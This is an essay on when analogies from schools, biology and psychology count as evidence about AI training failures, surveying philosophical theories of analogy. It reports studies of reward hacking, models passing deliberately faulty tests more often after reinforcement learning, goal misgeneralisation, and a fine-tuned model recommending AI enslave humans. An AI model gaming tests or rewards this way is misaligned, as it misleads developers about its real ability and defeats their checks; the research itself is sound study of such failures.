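# When analogies from education, psychology and biology count as evidence about AI training failures

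## What is an argument from analogy, and which ones are made about AI training?

An argument from analogy starts from two cases that are alike in known ways and concludes that they are alike in a further way. People often argue this way about how artificial intelligence (AI) training goes wrong, inferring something about AI models from a finding about evolution, schools, cheating or animal behaviour.

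Suppose a school's funding depends on its pupils' results in a yearly mathematics test. The teachers drop the topics that the test leaves out and have pupils spend the spring on old papers. The pupils' results improve, but they understand no more mathematics than before, and they would do worse on a differently worded test of the same syllabus. Now suppose a company trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write code. Nobody has time to read every program the model writes, so the company runs automatic tests on the programs and trains the model to pass a larger share of the tests. Someone who knows about the school may well expect the model to get better at passing tests without getting better at programming.

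The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of this reasoning, which in slightly simplified wording runs:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S also has a feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q, or something like it, Q*.

S is the source, the better-known case (here the school), and T is the target, the case the argument is about (the model). The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true, and how strongly the premises support it varies greatly between arguments.

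### Hesse's table

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for each case being compared. The labels in the left-hand column below go back to John Maynard Keynes's work on probability.

| | Source: the school | Target: the model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The school wants pupils to understand mathematics, which is hard to measure | The company wants programs that work, which is hard to check |
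| Positive analogy | A test score stands in for understanding | The share of tests passed stands in for working programs |
| Positive analogy | Funding follows the score, however the school gets it | Training strengthens whatever raised the score |
| Negative analogy | Teachers know what the test is for, and some refuse to drill | The training procedure responds to the score alone |
| Negative analogy | Pupils sit the test once a year | The tests run on a vast number of attempts |
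| Neutral analogy | Broad teaching returns once funding no longer depends on the test | Unknown: do the model's habits fade once training on the tests stops? |
| Conclusion | Scores rise and understanding does not (Q) | Test results rise and programming ability does not (Q*) |

The positive analogy is the list of known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is the list of things that are true of the source but not yet known to be true or false of the target. Q*, the feature that the argument infers for the target, belongs to the neutral analogy until someone argues for it.

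Hesse also distinguished two kinds of relation in the table. Horizontal relations are similarities across a row, such as the similarity between a test score and a share of tests passed. Vertical relations run down a column and connect facts within one case, often as cause and effect. In the school, tying money to scores causes the drilling, and the drilling causes scores to diverge from understanding. The argument depends heavily on that causal chain. If the teachers had drilled their pupils only because they were following a new textbook, the similarity between funding and training would give no reason to expect the same result in the model.

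### How training works

Filling in the right-hand column requires some knowledge of training. A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of connected units that pass information forward. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training consists of changing the weights.

The standard method is gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, L, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. The procedure works out, for each weight w, how L would change if w moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

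w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this step over very many examples. The developer's purpose enters the formula only through L, so if L measures the wrong thing, the weights move towards the wrong thing just as steadily.

Developers first pre-train a model on enormous amounts of text, largely to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of data to shape the model for some use. Much of the training after pre-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score for it (the reward), and is then updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. For language models,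 the reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

Either way, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes r\*(x, y), the true worth of output y in response to prompt x, which nobody observes directly, from r̃(x, y), the reward that training uses. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*. Early in training this may not matter, because outputs that score well on r̃ also tend to be good. With enough further training, the model can find outputs that raise r̃ but lower r\*.

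### Three ways it goes wrong

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training reward in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, the robot that Dharna and colleagues describe could hide things under tables if it were rewarded for reducing visible clutter. Some writers use the term only for behavior during training and call similar behavior in a deployed model "specification gaming".

Researchers can check for reward hacking directly in AI models, which isn't true of much else in this subject. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer. A model had three attempts, with feedback after each, and could decline to submit anything. The researchers counted a program that passed every test as gaming, since a correct program would have failed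 the faulty one. They tested four pairs of models in this and seven other settings. Each pair had one model from before a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and one from after it. The later model gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain some of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance of gaming it.

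*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a situation closer to the school's. Its experiments used small grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, while the hidden measure stayed the same or got worse.

So the person who reasoned from the school was partly right. But reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers has made models much better at mathematics and coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main recent advances. Q\*, as the table states it, is therefore false. Models trained on tests learn to program as well as to game the tests, so a school where drilling taught nothing is a poor guide to what they learn.

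In goal misgeneralisation, a different failure, a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent learned to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully past obstacles to the end and ignored the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that there was nothing wrong with the reward, which the agent received if and only if it took the coin. But "go to the end" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level. A "goal" here need not be an inner wish. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only that the model be capable of the intended task and that its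 behaviour fit some other goal.

Evidence that people exploit bad measures, like the drilled school's, is no evidence that an agent will run past the coin, because the coin game had a good measure.

The third failure, emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. For instance, it recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues suspect that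 the effect depends on the intent the training examples seem to display. They regard emergent misalignment as a distinct failure because the bad behaviour is diffuse and serves no evident goal. But they also report that other researchers produced it by fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, so the failures are not entirely separate.

### What people use analogies for

Much of the disagreement about analogies in AI arises because people use them for different purposes. The most modest use is to suggest a hypothesis. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the patterns a vibrating body would produce. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. The analogy was wrong as a description of atoms, but it had still given physicists something to look for.

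An analogy can also show that a hypothesis is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was studying synthetic compounds to treat spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that, so he conjectured that meperidine might relieve pain as morphine does. The similarity was a good reason to test meperidine for pain relief, but its use as a painkiller was justified only once tests on animals and then people had confirmed the conjecture.

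The most ambitious use of an analogy is to argue that a hypothesis is true, or at least more probable than before. This can work very well. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. The support can also be very weak, as when Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

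The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "worth taking seriously" from "probable to such and such a degree" because there is no reliable way to translate one into the other. The distinction is useful in AI. A researcher who says that schools give us a reason to keep a second, hidden set of tests is making a modest claim, and the results of those tests will show whether the concern was justified. A researcher who says that schools show reward hacking is inevitable is claiming much more on the same evidence.

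Some metaphors only explain, without supporting an inference. Teachers often describe gradient descent as walking downhill in fog, feeling for the slope underfoot, but nobody concludes that it shares a walker's other traits, such as fatigue. The Institute for Law & AI's review *AI is Like…* defines a metaphor as an implied comparison of unlike things and an analogy as a comparison that helps to predict or explain, but uses the words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them in similar ways. That is reasonable in a study of how language affects policy. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, though, because an explanatory metaphor can change minds without offering an argument. The review recounts a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style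 measures.

### The main imports

The same review collects 55 ways of describing AI, among them as a brain, an animal and an evolutionary process. Most are about AI in general. Those that bear on training failures, or on the study of them, are fewer:

| Source | The argument in brief |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection for reproduction gave humans other aims, so training for a reward may give a model other aims |
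| Critical periods | Some early experience has effects that later experience cannot undo, so early training data may too |
| Teaching to the test | Pressure on a score spoils the score, so pressure on a reward will spoil the reward |
| Human cheating and self-image | People who come to see themselves as cheats may do other wrongs, so a model that learns to hack rewards may too |
| Vaccination | Controlled exposure to a germ protects the body, so controlled exposure to a bad trait may protect a model |
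| Ape-language research | Researchers once read too much into the signing of apes, so they may be reading too much into the outputs of models |

The last row differs from the others because its source and target are research programmes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare studies of AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, and find that both rely on anecdote and lack control conditions. They also draw a second analogy, between animal and model, by likening reward hacking to the behaviour of a chimpanzee called Nim, who may have produced signs more or less at random until food arrived.

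In all of these cases a person chose the source, probably because it fitted. Some researchers now propose having computers look for connections between fields instead. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, notes that one method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements is called "Kalman filter" in control engineering, "Bayesian forecasting" in the study of drug doses and "data assimilation" in geoscience. Papers that share a problem may share neither vocabulary nor citations, so a specialist could easily miss the link. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) uses the idea historically, drawing on citation networks to argue that between six and twelve fields arrived separately at the same mathematics of abrupt change, depending on how strictly one defines "separately".

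To apply the proposal to training failures, one would gather the papers on teaching to the test and the papers on reward hacking, turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and calculate how close the two sets are. The method is appealing because it takes little compute, can cover thousands of papers, and does not depend on one person's choice of example.

Existing tools are not very good at the simpler job of finding an idea that transfers. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave eleven search systems research problems, each with 151 candidate papers, one of which came from another topic and held an idea that could help. The best systems placed that paper in their top ten for 26% of the problems, compared with about 7% by chance, while a language model that read and ranked the candidates did so for 81%. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before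 It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found in online forum posts that closeness between embeddings can also reflect something as trivial as text length.

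## What makes an argument from analogy sound?

Measuring how close two fields are provides evidence only if analogies between closer cases make better arguments. The idea that they do is old. Aristotle thought that any attribute two things share adds to their likeness, and David Hume wrote in 1779 that every departure from likeness weakens the evidence in proportion. But some similarities matter a great deal and others not at all, and the theories in this section are mostly attempts to identify the ones that matter.

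### Counting similarities

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill judged arguments from analogy by weighing the known points of agreement against the known points of difference. If two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that the second has any given further property of the first is 0.9. Mill required only that we know a good deal about both. He therefore rejected Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets, about which people knew very little, but accepted inferring the traits of a newly discovered plant from those of familiar ones. In 1956 Roy Harrod offered some mathematical support for the rule by treating the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. If most of the sampled properties also belong to the target, then most of the remaining ones probably do too.

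The table in the previous section lists three similarities and two differences between the school and the language model, so Mill's rule gives a probability of 3/5, or 60%. A supporter of the argument can add that the school and the company each have a pass mark, a marking scheme and a deadline, which raises the probability to 6/8, or 75%. A critic can instead add to the original table that pupils sleep, eat lunch, have parents and leave at eighteen, which lowers it to 3/9, or 33%. Neither has learned anything new about schools or models. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that nobody knows how to count properties and that nobody draws them at random, because people who present an analogy choose the similarities that help them and their opponents choose the differences.

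Even an honest count of similarities is not enough to make an argument from analogy sound. Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "is the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logic as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Every swan is the same colour as itself, if one swan matches a second then the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third then the first matches the third. All of this is true of congruent segments too. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. If every similarity added a little support, it would give us some reason.

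In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, the computer scientists Davies and Russell compare two inferences based on the same similarity. Someone examines a red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. The next red robin will very probably have legs longer than its beak too, but there is no reason to expect a scratch. Both inferences rest on the fact that the two birds are red robins, so the degree of similarity can't explain why only the first inference is good.

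Logic textbooks try to deal with this by advising readers to prefer causal similarities, ignore irrelevant ones and beware of weak analogies. These rules can conflict. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "suggestive" because its conclusion was so modest, while Mill dismissed it because Reid knew so little. The advice also tends to come too late to prevent mistakes. *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) gives two examples from physics. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so physicists inferred that it was a conserved substance. Light has waves, as sound and water do, so they inferred that it needed a medium, the ether, to carry it. Both conclusions were false, but a warning against weak analogies would not have helped these physicists, because the analogies were strong given what they knew.

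### Hesse's three requirements

Mary Hesse, whose two-column table the previous section used, proposed in 1966 that an acceptable argument from analogy must meet three requirements:

1. The similarities between source and target must include observable ones, of the kind people notice before they have a theory. She called this material analogy. An echo and a reflection are alike in this way.
2. The features within the source must stand in causal relations, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target.
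3. The target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations.

*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) sets out Hesse's simplest example, which is whether there are humans on the moon. The earth and the moon are both round, but only the earth has an atmosphere. Mill's rule would give an even chance of humans on the moon, because there is one similarity and one difference. Hesse's requirements lead to the right answer, that there are none, because roundness does nothing to produce humans and they cannot live without air.

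The best-known difficulty for Hesse's second requirement is Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve particulars in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. These included that both gave light of the same colour, moved fast and crookedly, travelled through metals, melted them, killed animals and left a smell of sulphur. The laboratory fluid was also attracted to points. Franklin did not know whether lightning was too, but he thought it probable and ended, "Let the experiment be made." He knew that the twelve particulars and the attraction to points went together in the laboratory fluid, but he knew of no causal connection between them. On Hesse's account he therefore had no acceptable argument, yet his argument was excellent, and metal rods do attract lightning.

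A defender of Hesse could answer that Franklin's list supported a further claim, that lightning is the electrical fluid, and that the attraction to points follows from this. That may be the best way to understand Franklin, but the long list of similarities is then the evidence for the identity. Even with the causal requirement, the argument still relies on counting similarities at an earlier step.

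An analogy based on a real causal connection can still lead to a false conclusion. Fish have gills because they live under water. Whales also live under water, so by analogy they should have gills, but they breathe air. Norton uses this case against George Joyce, an earlier writer who also thought that a causal connection separated good analogies from bad ones.

Hesse's third requirement worked well for heat. Conservation was essential to the theory of fluids, so she held that the analogy between heat and fluids became unacceptable when physicists found that heat is not conserved. But which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. The age of the pupils may be essential to an argument about how children learn but irrelevant to one about what happens when funding depends on test scores. Hesse's requirement applies to the two cases regardless of what someone wants to infer from them,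 so it can exclude good arguments.

### Gentner's matching of structure

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner gives a more precise account of which similarities matter. She distinguishes an attribute, which belongs to one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from a relation, which connects two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A higher-order relation connects other relations. For example, the sun's attraction of the planet *causes* the planet to revolve. To interpret an analogy, we match the objects, ignore their attributes and carry over their relations, preferring relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

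Her main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planet, but people who hear the comparison conclude only that the nucleus is more massive than the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system of relations and heat does not. For a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance R,

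F = G·M·m / R² = m·a

where F is the force between them, a is the planet's acceleration and G is a constant. If the attraction were weaker, the distance would grow; if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would go round it. An equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of masses in the first part, holds for the atom. Temperature appears in neither.

The theory explains why people don't defend comparing a battery to a reservoir on the grounds that both tend to be cylindrical. It is also practical, because its rules depend only on how the facts connect, so a computer program can apply them without any information about what the words mean.

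Judging an analogy by its systematicity, the extent to which the matching features are causally connected, can give the wrong result because it ignores whether a cause helps or hinders. In 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, and probably more hospitable to life. But present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica, and temperature is causally connected with life, so by systematicity the analogy gives more support to life on Mars today than to life on ancient Mars. This is backwards, because cold works against life.

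The same mistake is easy to make about training. Suppose the school had an inspector who punished teachers for drilling, and some teachers drilled anyway. A company that checks its model for cheating then resembles the school more closely than a company that doesn't, even though the company that doesn't check has more reason to expect cheating.

Surface features can also matter more than the theory allows. Archaeologists inferred that marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru probably showed who owned them from the fact that present-day Peruvian potters use similar marks to reclaim their work from shared kilns. Much of that argument depends on how similar the marks look.

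McKay's example counts against using systematicity as a score for soundness, as the Encyclopedia's entry observes. Gentner's original paper, however, describes how people interpret an analogy, and Gentner notes in a footnote that whether to accept the resulting inferences is a separate matter. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise describes systematicity as a preference that people show, and adds that they must still check an inference against what they know of the target. Some psychologists think causal analogies need a different treatment altogether, while Gentner's side replies that people handle them much as they handle mathematical ones, and McKay's example doesn't settle that dispute.

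### Bartha's prior association

Bartha's first condition, prior association, concerns only the source. It requires a clear connection there between the known similarities and the feature to be transferred. The connection may be causal, but it may also be a mathematical proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies. The second condition, potential for generalisation, requires that nothing we know rules out the same kind of connection in the target.

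He illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might conjecture that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. It would be hopeless to ask how similar a rectangle is to a box. Bartha asks instead how we know the result for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y = c for some constant c, so the area is

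x·(c − x)

Its rate of change, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2. Then y = c/2 as well, so the rectangle is a square.

The proof that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter relies on four critical features: a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, a fixed perimeter, and a calculus test for finding a maximum. Boxes have formulas for volume and surface area, the surface area is fixed, and calculus has a corresponding test for functions of two variables. The conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area is therefore worth trying to prove. It is true. For sides x, y and z, setting both rates of change to zero gives x = y = z. The analogy is sound despite the seemingly essential difference between two and three dimensions.

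Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reduces the assessment to two tests. At least one critical feature must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. A critical feature known to be absent from the target is a critical disanalogy. The argument can still pass if nobody knows whether the target has some of the other critical features.

To explain why not knowing of an obstacle can give us a reason to investigate a conclusion, Bartha asks us to imagine knowing less about the source. Suppose we knew no more about rectangles than we now know about boxes, and had not yet found out which rectangle has the largest area. We could not have dismissed the square, because further study might have shown it to be the right answer, as in fact it did. We are now in the same position with boxes, so we should not dismiss the cube. Bartha claims only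 that the argument shows a conclusion is worth investigating.

Even so, many arguments can pass Bartha's two tests. Sunlight is critical to most life on earth, Reid knew that the other planets receive it, and in 1785 nobody had shown that they lacked anything else life needs. Reid's conclusion was therefore worth taking seriously by Bartha's tests. Stebbing would have agreed, but Mill would not have. Bartha concedes that the theory may be too permissive.

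The method also depends on explaining the source correctly. In the school, teachers who understood the test may have chosen to drop the topics it left out. If their understanding helps cause the drilling, then a training procedure that responds only to a score lacks a critical feature. But schools that happened to drill may instead have got more money and grown, while the others shrank. Drilling could then have spread without anyone understanding the test, so the disanalogy would not be critical. Because the known facts about the model are the same in both cases, only research on schools can settle which explanation is correct.

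### Norton's local facts

John Norton thinks that all of these theories make the same mistake, which is to rely on a general rule. Philosophers notice that a simple rule allows bad arguments, so they add conditions, find new exceptions and add more conditions, and the result is "never quite embellished enough". In deductive logic, one may infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", whatever A and B are about. Norton believes that analogy has no such rule. In his view, a particular fact that covers both source and target justifies the inference, and he calls this the fact of analogy.

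His best example is Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join the lit part. Mountain tops on earth catch the sun before the plains do, so he inferred that the moon has mountains too. He also calculated that the tallest were about four miles high, using the distance from the edge of the lit part to a peak. A ray that grazes the moon at that edge and then strikes the peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle.

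Norton thinks the moon's similarity to the earth contributes almost nothing to Galileo's argument for lunar mountains, even though it looks like a standard argument from analogy. Galileo could just as well have pointed to someone turning their head in a lantern-lit room, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face. He needed the moon's changing dark patches to be shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that, the mountains and their heights followed by geometry. Accepting it was risky, since some vapour around the moon might have bent the light and produced something like a mirage.

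Scientists who regularly use analogies seem to treat them this way. Engineers have long supposed that a fluid flowing through a tube passes its momentum and its heat to the wall by the same process. If so, f/8 = St, where f measures the loss to friction and St measures the transfer of heat. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation would be useful for estimating heat transfer. Engineers test the analogy by measuring both quantities. The equation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

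An analogy can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. In this model, a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium the figure is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to suggest that it should split fairly easily, as it does. But the same model predicts the energy levels of nuclei badly. Asking whether a nucleus is "really like" a drop would not have helped with either result. The school analogy was similarly mixed, since it was right about gaming but wrong about programming.

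Bartha accepts that there is no universal rule and that Norton is right about Galileo, but he objects that in many good arguments the fact of analogy is established only at the end. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, which was what they were trying to find out. A mathematician who reasons from rectangles to boxes may later prove a theorem that covers any number of dimensions, but does not need the theorem to make the conjecture. Archaeologists have interpreted 20,000-year-old European cave paintings through the religious imagery of the San people of southern Africa, but any general fact about human beings that would justify this is either too vague to use or unproven. If only an established fact can justify an analogy, none of these people had an argument. Norton also advises finding the fact of analogy without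 giving a method for doing so.

I think the better advice depends on how much one can discover about the target.

A researcher who suspects that a certain kind of reward makes models cheat can test this by training a model with that reward, whereas nobody can question a cave painter. When a direct test is possible, Norton's insistence on finding out is hard to fault.

### Determination rules

Davies and Russell wanted a computer to draw conclusions by analogy only when it should. They asked what background knowledge, added to the premises, would make the conclusion certain.

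Two cars, Bob's and John's, are both 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks in good condition. John's is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's is red, but this tells us nothing about the colour of Bob's. The difference, according to Davies and Russell, is that we know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value, and we know that they do not determine its colour. Such knowledge is a determination rule. If F stands for the determining features and G for the feature they determine, the rule is that for any two things x and y,

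if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

Someone who knows the rule still has to look at one car to learn the price, so the source case supplies information that the rule lacks. If we already knew that every such Mustang is worth $3,500, we could price Bob's car without knowing about John's.

Many determination rules, such as the rule that nationality determines native language, hold in most cases but not all. For such rules, Davies (1988), in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance*, defines a statistical counterpart of determination called uniformity.

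An argument from analogy is as good as a deduction when its rule is true and the match is complete, but the rule is hard to get. When Schaumann guessed that meperidine would relieve pain, he had no list of everything that determines a drug's effects. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they have no such list and want to discover reactions that no theory predicted. In such cases, establishing the rule is at least as hard as establishing the conclusion.

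Writing out the rule can still expose an assumption. An argument that a model will game a test because people gamed a similar one may assume that the test alone determines whether a learner games it. That is false, because in a comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models gamed the same tasks more often after further reinforcement learning. A usable rule would have to mention at least how the learner was trained, and schoolteachers and language models don't match in that respect.

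### Can shared mathematics be enough?

Two cases are formally analogous when they share a mathematical structure, whatever they are made of. Ohm's law for a wire and Poiseuille's law for an ideal fluid in a pipe are a simple example:

Δv = i·R  and  Δp = V̇·k

The voltage difference Δv in a circuit equals the current i times a constant, and the pressure difference Δp in a pipe equals the rate of flow V̇ times a constant. Anyone who knows that both laws hold can work out an answer for one system by measuring the other. Nobody objects when engineers do this to predict stresses from water in pipes. People disagree about cases where scientists know the mathematics of the source but are still guessing at the target.

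Hesse thought a formal analogy useless for prediction when the two things share only their mathematics. The same equation describes a vibrating elliptical membrane and an acrobat keeping their balance, but nothing in the membrane resembles anything in the acrobat, so a new discovery about one gives no reason to expect anything of the other. Bartha is less strict about observable likeness, but he too requires that in the empirical sciences some of the relevant similarities have a known physical meaning, because he thinks an analogy makes a conclusion plausible by suggesting that one theory might eventually cover both cases. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noticed that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of matter. He proposed that electrical force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance. His argument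 depended on the mathematics, but also on both being forces and, as people then believed, acting at a distance.

The philosopher Mark Steiner argued that physicists have often relied on analogies without a physical reason to expect the results to be right. Schrödinger, for instance, guessed at a relativistic wave equation by manipulating symbols. Steiner thought the success of such guesses should puzzle us. Bartha replies that at least one step in each of these arguments has a physical basis.

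In *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, Fraser (2022) describes a case in which she finds no such step. At a certain temperature an iron bar becomes able to magnetise without an outside magnet. Physicists represent the bar as a lattice of atoms, each with a value called its spin, and study how strongly the spins at two points are correlated. In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson had a method for this problem that repeatedly rescales the description from short distances to long ones. Wilson and John Kogut noticed that the mathematics of a quantum field on a lattice is much the same. If one replaces time t with −it, a quantity that roughly describes a particle's chance of travelling from one point to another takes the same form as the correlation between spins. They used the method to construct a new model in particle physics, although a spin in a magnet and the value of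 a quantum field are physically quite different.

Fraser's example is good evidence that formal analogies can justify some conclusions. Physicists borrowed a way of constructing a model from work on magnets and applied it to particles. In both problems, infinitely many variables made the calculated quantities diverge, so a technique for dealing with this in one could reasonably be expected to help in the other. Fraser claims only that the resulting model was worth taking seriously, and holds that stronger support would require a physical analogy. So someone who found the same equation in a study of schools and a study of reward hacking would have good reason to try the schools' remedies on models. But to conclude that the two problems had the same kind of cause, they would need to know what the symbols stand for in each study.

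### Five questions for the cases

The theories disagree about what makes an analogy sound, but between them they suggest five questions to ask about any particular one.

1. Is the source finding itself well established? Every theory here takes this for granted, though Mill's demand for knowledge of both cases comes close to it, and Bartha counts the strength of the prior association when he ranks arguments. Norton would give the question less weight. Once Galileo knew how the moon's shadows formed, it no longer mattered much what he had seen on earth. Gentner's rules work on what people believe about the source, so a famous but mistaken finding would transfer as smoothly as a true one.

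2. What causes the effect there? This is Hesse's causal condition, and the most common form of Bartha's prior association. Franklin is the standing objection. Bartha would accept a reliable correlation or a proof in place of a cause, and Hesse would not.

3. Are those causes present in the target? Davies and Russell require a match on every determining feature. Bartha is content if one critical feature is known to be present and none is known to be absent. Norton wants evidence from the target itself. An argument can therefore pass Bartha's test on the day someone thinks of it and need years of experiments to pass Norton's.

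4. Is there a critical disanalogy? The question comes from Hesse's third requirement, as Bartha amended it to depend on the conclusion. Mill would count every difference against the argument, and Bartha only those that remove something the source's explanation needs. McKay's frozen lakes add a complication, because the target may also contain something that prevents the effect, or lack something that held it back in the source.

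5. Does the analogy predict something a rival account denies? None of these theories makes this a condition of soundness. It is closest to Norton, who thinks the way to assess an analogy is to test it. Bartha could reasonably object that analogies are most useful early on, before anyone knows what the rivals are, and how far a successful prediction should raise anyone's confidence is a matter for probability theory. But without such a prediction it is hard to tell what an analogy has contributed. A model that passes all its tests may have learned to game them, as the school suggests, or may simply have learned to program. Ordinary tests cannot separate the two, but faulty ones like those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can.

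## Can an analogy raise the probability of its conclusion?

A hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is probably false. Schaumann would have had good reason to test meperidine for pain relief even if he put the chance of success at one in twenty, because a new painkiller is valuable and a test on a few more mice costs little. It is a different claim to say that the curled tails of his mice made pain relief more probable, because that means he should have raised his estimate after seeing them, whatever it was before.

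Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of confidence, makes this second claim exact. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, relative to background knowledge K, if

P(H | E, K) > P(H | K)

The right-hand side is the prior, the probability of H before anyone takes E into account. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(H | E, K) = P(H | K) · P(E | H, K) / P(E | K)

Evidence E raises the probability of a hypothesis H when E is more likely if H is true than it is overall. To "confirm" a hypothesis in this sense is only to raise its probability, even if just from 1% to 2%.

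### Old evidence

Arguments from analogy are hard to fit into this definition. Suppose someone already knows that schools drill pupils for tests and that companies train models on tests, and then notices the likeness. Both facts are already in K, so P(H | E, K) equals P(H | K) and the analogy does not confirm H. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be impossible to express an argument from analogy as a single proposition E, and that people often use analogies to support hypotheses so new that they have no prior probability to raise.

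One possible solution is a rule that lets people raise their confidence whenever they notice a good analogy, but this faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He argues that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

Wesley Salmon and others avoid the problem by using analogies earlier, to help set a hypothesis's prior. Observations can make a hypothesis the most probable one only if its prior is high enough to be taken seriously, and Salmon thought analogy was one of the main ways to show that it deserves such a prior. On this account, someone who notices the likeness between schools and models has found a reasonable place to start but hasn't confirmed anything. This works only for new hypotheses. Other Bayesians also let people revise the prior of an old hypothesis,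 as archaeologists do when they return to familiar finds with a new interpretation. They escape van Fraassen's objection because they don't follow a rule, but their theory therefore doesn't specify how large the revision should be. It equally allows the school analogy to raise someone's probability from 10% to 15% or from 10% to 90%.

The problem of old evidence disappears when researchers learn something new about the source of an analogy, such as the result of a new experiment on mice. It is still unclear whether a finding about one thing should change anyone's confidence about another. Philosophers have debated this most thoroughly in a case from physics.

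### Black holes in the laboratory

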